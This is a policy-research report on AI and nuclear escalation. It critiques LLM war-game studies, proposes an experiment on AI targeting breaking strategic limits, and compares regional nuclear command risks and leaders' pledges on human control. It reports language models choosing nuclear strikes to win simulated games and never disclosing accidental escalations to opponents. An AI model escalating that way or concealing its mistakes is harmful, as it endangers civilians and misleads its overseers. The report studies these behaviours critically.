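Press reports differ on whether "95%" refers to nuclear signals or nuclear use, because Payne's paper gives the same figure for both. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for theatre use in 95%. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first figure in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. The rates of theatre use for single models are lower because a game counts if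 either side crosses the threshold. Of the 42 sides in the tournament, 32 (76%) crossed it.

Even the second 95% may be slightly too high as a measure of actual use, because it counts every action that scores 450 or more. These actions include two kinds of strategic threat, scored at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. Models made such threats three times before either side had used a weapon.

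The scoring rules help explain these rates. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a five-point lead won the game. Strategic threats earned little territory until one side had crossed the threshold for theatre nuclear use. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. GPT-5.2 usually held back in open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. Payne takes this as support for the theory that rivals exploit restraint, but under these rules the more restrained side would lose ground whatever its opponent's reasoning.

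GPT-5.2 crossed the theatre threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, two states were competing for mining rights that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a theatre nuclear weapon and won.

The deadline may not have caused all of this change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

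### After the first nuclear strike

Models reached all-out strategic war only three times, although 20 of the 21 games crossed the threshold for theatre nuclear use. All three were in games with deadlines. In one, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. The other two were accidents caused by Payne's program, which had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any nuclear-level action a model chose with a more escalatory one. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a wider campaign of theatre strikes in the other, and the program changed both into attacks on cities.

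These results suggest that theatre use can stay limited, but the rules of the games make that look easier than it would be. Nearly nine in ten games ended because one side had gained enough territory, which prevented any further reply, whereas a real government that lost a province to nuclear attack would still have its missiles and could respond. A nuclear strike on a military base in the enemy's homeland also scores only 575 on the scale, so a game could stay well short of "all-out war" after an attack that most governments would regard as strategic.

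Opponents rarely de-escalated after a nuclear-level action. They did so after 25% of the 268 such actions for which Payne could observe the next turn. Most of those actions were signals or threats, although Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents the figure as the response to nuclear use. For actions scoring 450 or more, the main text of Payne's paper gives a de-escalation rate of 18%, while an appendix gives 14% (four of 28 cases). With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 33%.

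Even the models that de-escalated did so only by being less aggressive. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

The models also handled accidents badly. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended. That side was prompted to consider explaining, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Some models reasoned that an accident helped them by making them look reckless. The crew of B-59 faced a similar problem in 1962, when they could see what American ships were doing but not why.

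### How much the question matters

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) describes a much larger test with no opponent and no score. Two experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. In these, a model had to recommend one of five responses to a nuclear-armed state: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, with the options in random order.

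Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in this study, but in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament. Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would use one in about 28% of games of that length. The rest must come from other differences, such as an opponent that hits back, a score that rewards escalation and a deadline.

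The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers put the same escalation prompt to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. A staff officer who asks only once would not know that the model might recommend a non-nuclear option if asked again.

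The models' answers depended more on which state they were advising than on the sentences added to the prompt. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. When they added that the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of answers choosing nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, the effect was significant only for DeepSeek.

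The researchers found no significant difference between the strategic and tactical versions for six of the eight models. This gives little evidence that the models treat theatre weapons as a separate kind of decision, but the test was crude because the options listed "nuclear force" without specifying its size. The options also did not include asking for more information, which may be the best response for an officer who does not know whether a radar serves nuclear forces.

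Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language of the prompt can affect what models recommend. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last of ten rounds against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians in the prompt. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

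Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language. Language affected the other models more, especially when their side was already winning and had no need to launch. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese.

Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or of the model's reasoning was responsible. Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. The English result may be more worrying for a military staff, although the Japanese one attracted the attention. A seemingly routine instruction to write the analysis in English raised the launch rate from its original 40% to 93%.

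### Can better instructions fix it?

If wording can make a model more aggressive, different wording should also be able to make it more careful. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera and colleagues' game using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed the instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and ran each version ten times.

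| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. The eight nations took about six nuclear actions in all ten runs with the original settings, and none with the prompt about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

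One small model and ten runs per version are not enough to support that conclusion, though it is encouraging that such an easy change worked at all. A low temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is restrained. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so the prompt may have produced restraint partly by sacrificing those objectives.

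In the hypothetical formula for the strait, a prompt about de-escalation raises λ, but it can't correct a risk the software recorded as zero.

### A simulated war over Taiwan

Leo Keay, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, argues that games like Payne's are too abstract to tell us much about real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose the conventional campaign in the region, not when their state was about to collapse. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and had military targets.

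In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate a war over Taiwan. They gave the model a theory of escalation and the record of a tabletop exercise in which 15 officers, academics, congressional staff and analysts had played out the conflict. The model then generated 100 versions of the war for each of four situations.

In the version closest to the exercise, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of runs and China in about 15%. Only 2% ended in catastrophic escalation. When the researchers gave the United States more theatre weapons, China used nuclear weapons first in about 10% of runs and won 19%, down from 32%. When they had the United States strike the invasion force with nuclear weapons early in the war, China replied with theatre weapons in about a quarter of runs, and 13.7% ended in a general strategic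 exchange.

Keay and Peters conclude that the United States needs more theatre weapons and should consider using them first. The Heritage Foundation published both their paper and Peters and Glickman's case for such weapons, which isn't a reason to dismiss the simulations. But the figures only weakly support so large a recommendation. Chance could easily produce a drop in Chinese first use from 15 runs in 100 to ten. The 13.7% figure is also odd, because 100 runs can't produce a fraction of a percent unless the researchers excluded some runs or averaged the results in another way. RUSI's account describes decisive victories as rare, yet one side or the other won 53% of the runs in the first version.

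More importantly, Keay and Peters used a single model to control both sides, while Payne used a separate model for each, with each side's intentions hidden from the other. When one model generates both sides' intentions, inadvertent escalation has little chance to occur unless the instructions call for misunderstandings. The model also worked from the exercise record and from the theory that limited nuclear war can settle into a dangerous but bounded balance. Where its results agree with the exercise and the theory, this is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

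The two sets of simulations don't really contradict each other on whether theatre nuclear use stays limited. Both rarely reached all-out war. But Payne's games often stopped when one side had won enough territory, and Keay and Peters removed much of the uncertainty about intentions that could make a limited strike escalate. The table compares four studies that used GPT-5.2 or its predecessor.

| Study | The model's task | What the set-up encourages | Nuclear use |
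|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one response to a crisis | Nothing in particular | Under 2% of answers |
| Keay and Peters | Write both sides of a war over Taiwan | Following a supplied theory and exercise record | First use in about 20% of runs in the first version |
| Payne | Lead one state against another model | Escalating further than the opponent | 17% of open-ended games, 100% with a deadline |
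| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game | Winning, with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games played by language models provide data about the models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because of what strategists and governments say publicly. The classic texts dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that opponents will believe them. Private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

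### What these games leave out

In all of these studies, the model plays or advises a national leader. It has information about the aim of the war and chooses the weapon, so no limit has to pass from one level of command to another. When Gemini attacked cities on the fourth turn, it made a terrible strategic decision, but its forces carried it out exactly. Decoupling in the strait requires a planner who doesn't know what the president wants or what the radar does.

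In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2's wider campaign came closest to decoupling. The model described the campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", but a random draw in Payne's program turned it into an attack on cities. The result is therefore not evidence of how often real forces would exceed a leader's limits.

The results still matter to a headquarters that asks a language model to compare plans. A model's tendency to recommend nuclear threats probably also affects how it assesses escalation in a conventional campaign, where nobody is looking for a nuclear decision. Inconsistency is also a problem, because the model can give different answers to the same question and the commander may see only the first.

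*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) comes closer to testing decoupling. It gave 20 models the documents for ten invented crises and asked for a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff works out what higher command wants, what it forbids and what is still unknown before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 criteria for the briefs, each describing a requirement to meet or a mistake to avoid. In one crisis, American forces protect Cuban civilians while separate plans for overthrowing the government await a decision in Washington. To write a good brief, a model has to recognize that the two must stay separate, because mixing them would make the protection mission look like an invasion.

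The best model got 62% of the items right. On average, the models met 72% of the requirements about constraints and 66% of those about the higher mission and intent, so they often included strategic limits in the plan but missed many. They met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright and only 33% of those they had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions, and under 2% were false or unsupported statements. A commander could therefore find no errors in such a brief and still not learn of a reason to spare a target.

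Some of these omissions may be due to the test's 3,000-word limit. The test also didn't compare the models' briefs with briefs by human officers, and a tired staff might do worse than the models. But the test included recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so its results are a better guide to current systems than Payne's.

Research on tactical decisions covers a different part of the problem. In *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), a model runs a checkpoint under written rules that forbid lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent and require defensive monitoring when intent is unclear. Such rules work only when the sensors can detect the relevant fact, and a camera can't detect what a radar's data are used for. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines how often models choose to attack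 "dual-use" targets, but it uses the term for civilian sites with military uses, such as power stations.

Human war games with autonomous forces test machines at the level this report is about, because people still make the strategic decisions. In a 2020 RAND game of this kind, machine-speed decisions sped up escalation. Rivera and colleagues also cite research by Emery (2021) that found more nuclear use in heavily computerised war games, perhaps because the computer models left out the moral and political concerns that human players felt. But computerising a game is different from giving its commanders automated forces, and neither source compares machines with and without strategic guidance.

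### An experiment that would test decoupling

A direct test would give different staffs the same mission and targets, and vary only what they know and who writes the plan. Each staff would have to stop the coastal state from attacking ships in the strait. A planner would recommend strikes from a list of 60 possible targets, and a human officer would approve each strike, reject it or refer it to higher command.

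Half the planners would receive the president's guidance, including the ban on striking nuclear forces. The others would receive only the order to protect shipping. In each group, officers would write half of the plans and AI software would write the other half, with the same files and deadline. All the officers who approve the strikes would know about the ban, so that any difference in their decisions would come from the plans.

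Six of the 60 targets would secretly serve the coastal state's nuclear forces, two for each row of the table.

| Where the nuclear link appears | What the result would reveal |
|---|---|
| In the target's file | Whether the planner gives a known danger enough weight, with and without guidance |
| Only in the memory of a specialist, who will answer if asked | Whether anybody suspects a gap and makes the call |
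| Nowhere on the attacker's side | How many mistakes would happen however good the planner was |

The main result would be the share of these targets that the officer approves against the president's wishes. The researchers would also record what the planner recommended, to see whether the mistake began with the planner or the officer failed to catch it. They would also need to count the ordinary targets that the officer referred upward, because a staff that refers every target would never break the ban but would fail to protect any ships.

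If guidance stops planners from recommending the first pair of targets, their mistake was not knowing how much importance to give a consideration. If they still recommend the second pair, they are missing a fact. AI software might well do better than officers on the first pair, since it can read every file without getting tired.

The experiment would need about 400 approvers. Suppose approvers let through 10% of one kind of linked target when officers write the plans and 20% when software does. Researchers would need about 200 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each approver sees two targets of each kind, so each group would need about 100 approvers, or more if one person's two decisions tend to go the same way. Planting more linked targets would reduce the number of people needed but might teach approvers to suspect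 every radar. An experiment of this size is feasible, since the Israeli study of trust in targeting software had 2,015 participants.

A second round could increase the list from 60 targets to 300 with no extra time. If software caused no extra mistakes in the first round but many in the second, the number of proposals would be the problem, and limiting it might help more than improving the model.

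These two rounds would measure whether limits were broken, but not whether that led to escalation. To test the link, a separate team could play the coastal state's leaders, see only the damage from the approved strikes, and estimate after each strike whether the state's nuclear forces were under attack. The team might miss some violations and be alarmed by a few permitted strikes. An armed force could run the exercise with its own officers and targeting software. A university would probably have to use commercial models and retired officers, which would test the theory but not the systems now in use.

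## Which forces and crises are most exposed

In the strait scenario, the coastal state's leaders kept control of their nuclear weapons and had hours to consider most strikes. Some real nuclear powers would be more exposed. Seven conditions largely determine a country's exposure, either by making decoupling more likely or by making its consequences worse.

### Seven conditions

Pre-delegation makes decoupling more likely because the permission reflects what the leader wanted when signing it. Suppose the coastal state's leader lets missile commanders fire if enemy troops land, then opens ceasefire talks three days later. A commander who hasn't heard about the talks could still fire when a small rescue party comes ashore.

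Lost communications have a similar effect on orders of every kind. A brigade that can't reach leaders in the capital works from its last instructions, and those leaders can't find out what the brigade has done.

Control also weakens when several commands act at once, because each sees only its own part of the war. On the same night, a navy might sink a submarine, an air force might bomb a radar and a cyber unit might disable a satellite ground station. Each may have approval and stay within its limits, but the opponent sees three attacks on its nuclear forces. SIPRI expects misreadings to be more common in wars with several theatres and participants.

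Reliance on theatre nuclear weapons makes decoupling more likely and more dangerous. A state that plans to stop an invasion with short-range nuclear missiles has to move them towards the front before the invaders arrive. It also has to be able to fire them if field commanders lose contact with the capital, which means giving those commanders more control. And it may need to use them early in the war, before other options have run out.

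Short flight times mainly make the consequences of a mistake worse, because they leave little time to correct it. A missile fired to a range of 70 km is in the air for about two minutes, ignoring air resistance, while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. But a state may hesitate to use nuclear weapons on a neighbour when the fallout could drift back.

High alert leaves leaders even less time to decide. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready for launch on warning, which means firing them after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Leaders who mistook a conventional strike for a nuclear one could launch within minutes.

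A small or vulnerable arsenal makes each loss more alarming, because a few destroyed launchers may be a large share of the force. Sethi warns in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that AI that helps one side find the other's nuclear forces could push the weaker side into riskier postures. A leader who expects to lose the force early has a reason to disperse it, raise its alert level and pre-delegate authority to use it.

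### When leaders are cut off

A missile crew may be physically able to fire a nuclear weapon without having the authority to do so. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state gives its crews this ability at some point, and that states differ mainly in when they do it. The United States did it in peacetime during the Cold War, and British submarine crews can still launch without contact with London. China seems to wait until it orders a launch, possibly after suffering a nuclear attack. Narang thinks Pakistan and North Korea would probably give crews this ability early in a crisis, because they expect to lose contact with their forces. This is a hypothesis based on their strategies and equipment, since governments keep the procedures secret.

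Perimeter was the Soviet system for passing launch authority to duty officers if the leadership fell silent. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leaders also had to have activated it in a crisis, and sensors had to have detected nuclear explosions. The officers, in a deep bunker, could then fire special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. This could make leaders calmer, because a leader who doubted a warning could wait for proof, knowing that somebody would retaliate if it turned out to be true. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but little is known about how it works now.

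North Korea's law of September 2022 sets a much lower bar. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. But if an enemy attack endangers the system that controls them, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The wording could refer to a computerised launch or to standing orders for officers, and outsiders don't know whether North Korea has prepared either.

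The two arrangements differ most in their triggers. Perimeter required nuclear explosions, whereas North Korea's law requires only a threat to the country's command system, which a conventional missile or a cyberattack could pose. South Korea openly plans conventional strikes on the North's missile launchers and leaders in a war. The law is probably meant to deter those strikes, and it may exaggerate what Kim would really do. But if allied planners ordered the bombing of a communications bunker to stop the artillery aimed at Seoul, they could meet the law's condition for nuclear use without knowing that the bunker had a nuclear role.

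### Pakistan's Nasr missile

Nasr is a truck-mounted missile that Pakistan developed to stop an Indian invasion. Pakistani planners feared Cold Start, an Indian concept for a quick conventional attack that would end before Pakistan resorted to nuclear weapons. Khalid Kidwai, former head of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, expected eight or nine brigades (32,000 to 36,000 troops) to attack within two to four days.

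*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Pakistan has about 170 warheads. Each Nasr launcher carries four missiles. Their range of up to 70 km is too short to reach strategic targets in India, so they appear to be solely for use against invading troops. US intelligence has listed the Nasr as deployed since 2013, and The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) describes it as still in service.

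Pakistani officials insist that the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs chaired by the prime minister, would control every weapon throughout a war. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who once ran arms control at the Strategic Plans Division, is less sure. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019), he thinks the warheads probably need codes from the centre, but he expects Pakistan to lean towards "partial pre-delegation" once it deploys them, with standing instructions for field commanders to follow if communications fail.

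Narang is more worried that few physical barriers may stop a crew from firing without an order once it has fitted the warheads, even if the rules still require one. If commanders could not reach the leadership, Pakistan might have ten red lines for nuclear use instead of one, because each brigadier with a Nasr battery would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatened the state.

Suppose each of ten isolated brigadiers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to fire. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one fires is about 40%. If they all react to the same reports in the same way, that chance could be as low as 5%. Software that gave every battery the same picture of the battle could therefore reduce the number of separate judgments, but an error in that picture could lead all ten to fire.

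In 2002 Kidwai named four developments that could lead to nuclear use: loss of territory, destruction of Pakistan's forces, economic strangulation and internal instability. Khan says the criteria are deliberately imprecise. The imprecision may help Pakistan deter India, but it gives little guidance to a brigadier cut off from command. The brigadier may see Indian tanks but can't tell how much territory Pakistan has lost elsewhere, or whether the prime minister is about to accept a ceasefire.

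Khan and Narang both wrote in 2019, and neither could test their account against a real deployment. Some of their apparent disagreement arises because Khan mainly describes the authority to use nuclear weapons, while Narang mainly describes the ability to use them. Khan adds that nuclear units have their own communications network and that conventional field commanders have no say in nuclear use. In 2012, Pakistan's military announced a "fully automated" command support system, which it described as a tool for following events and tracking missiles in flight, not one that could order a launch.

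A 2025 constitutional amendment has since created Pakistan's National Strategic Command under a four-star army general, and the first commander took up the post in July 2026. The Media Line's *Pakistan Elevates General To Lead New Nuclear Command* reports that the National Command Authority keeps final authority over nuclear use. However, Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) notes that the army chief gains full command over the Strategic Plans Division. Putting the forces under one commander could reduce the danger of several commands acting at once, but it doesn't settle what a Nasr crew could do after losing contact.

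*Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief* (Banerji, 2026) reports that it is also unclear how a new Army Rocket Force Command will fit in. According to The Week, the rocket force should give Pakistan more room to fight conventionally before using even tactical nuclear weapons. That would make early nuclear use less likely, provided India could tell the rocket force's launchers from nuclear ones.

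### The fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism and avoided Pakistani military targets. It probably lost several aircraft that day. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) suggests that India may have made its own aircraft more vulnerable by sparing Pakistan's air defences to avoid escalation. If so, India kept to its strategic limit despite the tactical disadvantage.

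The limit loosened the next day. After what it described as a Pakistani drone attack, India sent drones against air-defence radars and called this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied the first attack, so many Pakistanis saw India's reply as new aggression. They also had reason to see attacks on Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, as an escalation from drones over smaller Indian towns. Each radar India destroyed also made a larger air campaign easier, which suited the Indian air force whatever the political message.

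India reportedly used two types of Israeli drone, Harpy and Harop, which crash into their targets. Harpy's manufacturer describes it as an autonomous weapon that searches for radar signals and attacks their source. Harop has a camera that lets an operator choose the target. India's use of weapons capable of autonomous attack is therefore fairly well documented, but whether any of them selected a target by itself in this conflict is not. Harpy is decades old and can follow a radar signal without modern AI.

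The evidence for AI in targeting is thinner. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, report that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94%. They conclude that one strike in 17 could be wrong. That follows only if the 94% refers to strikes and officers accept every recommendation. Nazir and Imtiaz don't explain what counted as accurate. They also describe AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which spread online during the fighting.

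On the night of 9 May India widened its attacks to major air bases, including some near nuclear-related sites:

- **Nur Khan.** This base is just over a mile from the organisation responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, BusinessWorld reports. An Indian officer said the strike hit an operations command centre. Christopher Clary, the political scientist who wrote the Stimson study, warned that Pakistan may have seen more danger in the attack than India intended.
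- **Sargodha.** Repair contracts indicate damage to the runway at this F-16 base, which analysts had earlier thought had a nuclear role. The wider complex extends into the Kirana Hills, long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Local videos suggested an explosion there, but India denied targeting the site. Kristensen and colleagues think the explosion might have been unintentional.

No public evidence shows that AI chose either base. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites press reports that American officials became particularly concerned after the Nur Khan strike. But they were already alarmed before it. Vice President JD Vance had called India's prime minister at about 9 pm Pakistani time on 9 May, before the heaviest attacks, after receiving worrying intelligence that the US government has not disclosed.

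On 10 May Pakistan reportedly convened its National Command Authority. The defence minister played down the meeting and then denied it had happened. Leaders may find such ambiguity useful, but an Indian analyst or program assessing Pakistan's nuclear intentions would have had two contradictory official signals.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. It finds that the escalation was mainly deliberate and that both sides thought they could control it, though the interviewees disagreed about how much incentive there was to use nuclear weapons first. The two countries' directors of military operations also had a working hotline, which they used to agree the ceasefire. The conflict is therefore a poor example of decoupling. It better illustrates overconfidence, since both governments, McClafferty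 argues, took greater conventional risks because they believed nuclear war was unlikely.

The conflict also didn't test the most worrying part of Pakistan's plans, which is the use of Nasr missiles to stop invading columns. Ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, and neither army tried to seize territory, so Pakistan had no columns to stop. There is also no public evidence that a battery commander lost contact with the leadership.

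### What separate storage and extra approvals cost

A former head of Pakistan's missile complex said in 2013 that the country stored each warhead as three or four parts, each in a different place, and would assemble it only at "the eleventh hour". China and India also typically keep warheads apart from deployed launchers in peacetime. Crews without warheads can't launch a nuclear strike, even if their software recommends one. Assembly takes several orders and many people, so leaders have more chances to notice that a crisis started with a mistake.

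The drawback is that the weapon may not be ready in time. If a warhead's parts travel in four convoys, and each convoy independently has a 90% chance of getting through an air attack, all four arrive only about 66% of the time. An attacker could also bomb the storage sites, or spot the convoys and conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

Khan describes three choices for Pakistan in a crisis. It could leave the warheads in storage, which is the most stable choice but the weakest deterrent. It could disperse the parts and assemble them near the front on orders from the centre, though this could still fail after a surprise attack. Or it could disperse complete weapons with some pre-delegation, which makes them more usable but harder to control. Khan thinks that with an invasion under way, ensuring the weapons work would probably take priority over preventing their misuse. Separate storage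 may therefore protect Pakistan well in peacetime but be abandoned when an error is most likely.

Requiring multiple approvals involves a similar trade-off. Suppose three officials must all agree to a launch, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving one. If they judge independently, the chance that all three do so is one in 1,000. But if each is reachable only 90% of the time in a war, all three will be available for a justified order only 73% of the time. Even if the rules stay the same, AI could weaken this safeguard by giving all three officials the same mistaken assessment, which could bring the chance of a wrong approval close to the 10% for a single official.

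Both measures give the state under attack more time to find out what happened before it responds with nuclear weapons, but neither stops a conventional strike from breaking the limits a president has set.

### Four settings compared

In the table, D marks what official texts, official statements or observed events document. I marks an estimate or inference.

| Setting | What could loosen control | What could make a mistake worse | What reduces the danger |
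|---|---|---|---|
| US and China over Taiwan | Many commands fighting at sea, in the air, in space and online (I) | Chinese fears for its second-strike force (I) | China's no-first-use policy (D); late handover of launch ability (I) |
| NATO and Russia | Allies with different limits (I); up to 2,000 Russian theatre warheads (I) | Missiles ready for launch on warning (D) | Large, varied arsenals (D); Russian theatre warheads in central depots (I) |
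| India and Pakistan | Nasr near the front (D as a plan); early handover of launch ability (I) | Flight times of a few minutes (D); about 170 Pakistani warheads (I) | Separate storage in peacetime (D); a military hotline (D) |
| Korean peninsula | The 2022 law (D); fragile communications (I) | A small northern arsenal (I); southern plans to strike leaders and launchers (D) | Kim's sole command in peacetime (D in law, I in practice) |

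A war over Taiwan would probably involve more AI-generated targets than the other crises, since the United States already uses AI targeting software on a large scale and China is investing heavily in military AI. China's tight control of its warheads should give its leaders some protection against a commander acting alone. But the Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a move towards launch on warning, which would leave those leaders less time to interpret an attack on a radar or command post shared by conventional and nuclear forces.

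Russia can lose a radar or several bombers and still retaliate, as the war in Ukraine has shown. In a war with NATO, the danger comes more from the number of theatre weapons and from how quickly a regional nuclear strike could set off alerts on both sides.

The Korean peninsula looks the most exposed of the four. American and South Korean forces would have strong military reasons to destroy North Korean launchers and command posts quickly, and good software for finding them. North Korea has a small arsenal, probably poor communications, and a law that makes such an attack grounds for immediate nuclear retaliation. This ranking relies heavily on inference because North Korea's actual procedures are secret. Kim has a strong reason for restraint, since using nuclear weapons would probably end his rule, but an officer who believes Kim is already dead may not show the same restraint.

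## What could keep tactical AI tied to strategic limits

Governments have responded to military AI mainly by promising that humans will stay in control, but most of these promises do not cover conventional strikes that could provoke a nuclear reply.

### What the pledges cover

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They also promised procedures to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do, as Su, Chernavskikh and Wan note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Like the American promise for the 2026 review conference, these commitments cover the advice a president receives as well as the launch order.

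The United States put similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it before the international launch that November. Citing confidential American sources, Saltini reports in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) that some governments feared the wording would make nuclear weapons seem legitimate. It reappeared in a document that more than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed after a summit in 2024. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

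In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted by BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). That wording does not cover the use of AI to advise the people making the decision.

The latest understanding, from Presidents Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, is wider and vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview the next day that they had agreed people should have a part in every military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as reported in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). China's state news agency said only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to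 Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, as TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The written statement from the same summit, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI.

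The table applies the three pledges to the strait.

| Decision | 2022 statement | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president orders a nuclear strike | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software drafts the president's nuclear options | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A regional staff adopts an AI plan to destroy every coastal radar | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but the staff's approval is enough |
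| An officer approves a strike on the shared bunker | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but the officer's approval is enough |
| A drone chooses a radar and attacks it | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear, since one radar may not be "major" |

People approved every strike that caused trouble in the strait, so even the widest pledge would have changed nothing. American rules for conventional weapons don't fill the gap. According to the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), they require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a lower standard than the nuclear one. An officer can judge carefully without knowing about the buried cable.

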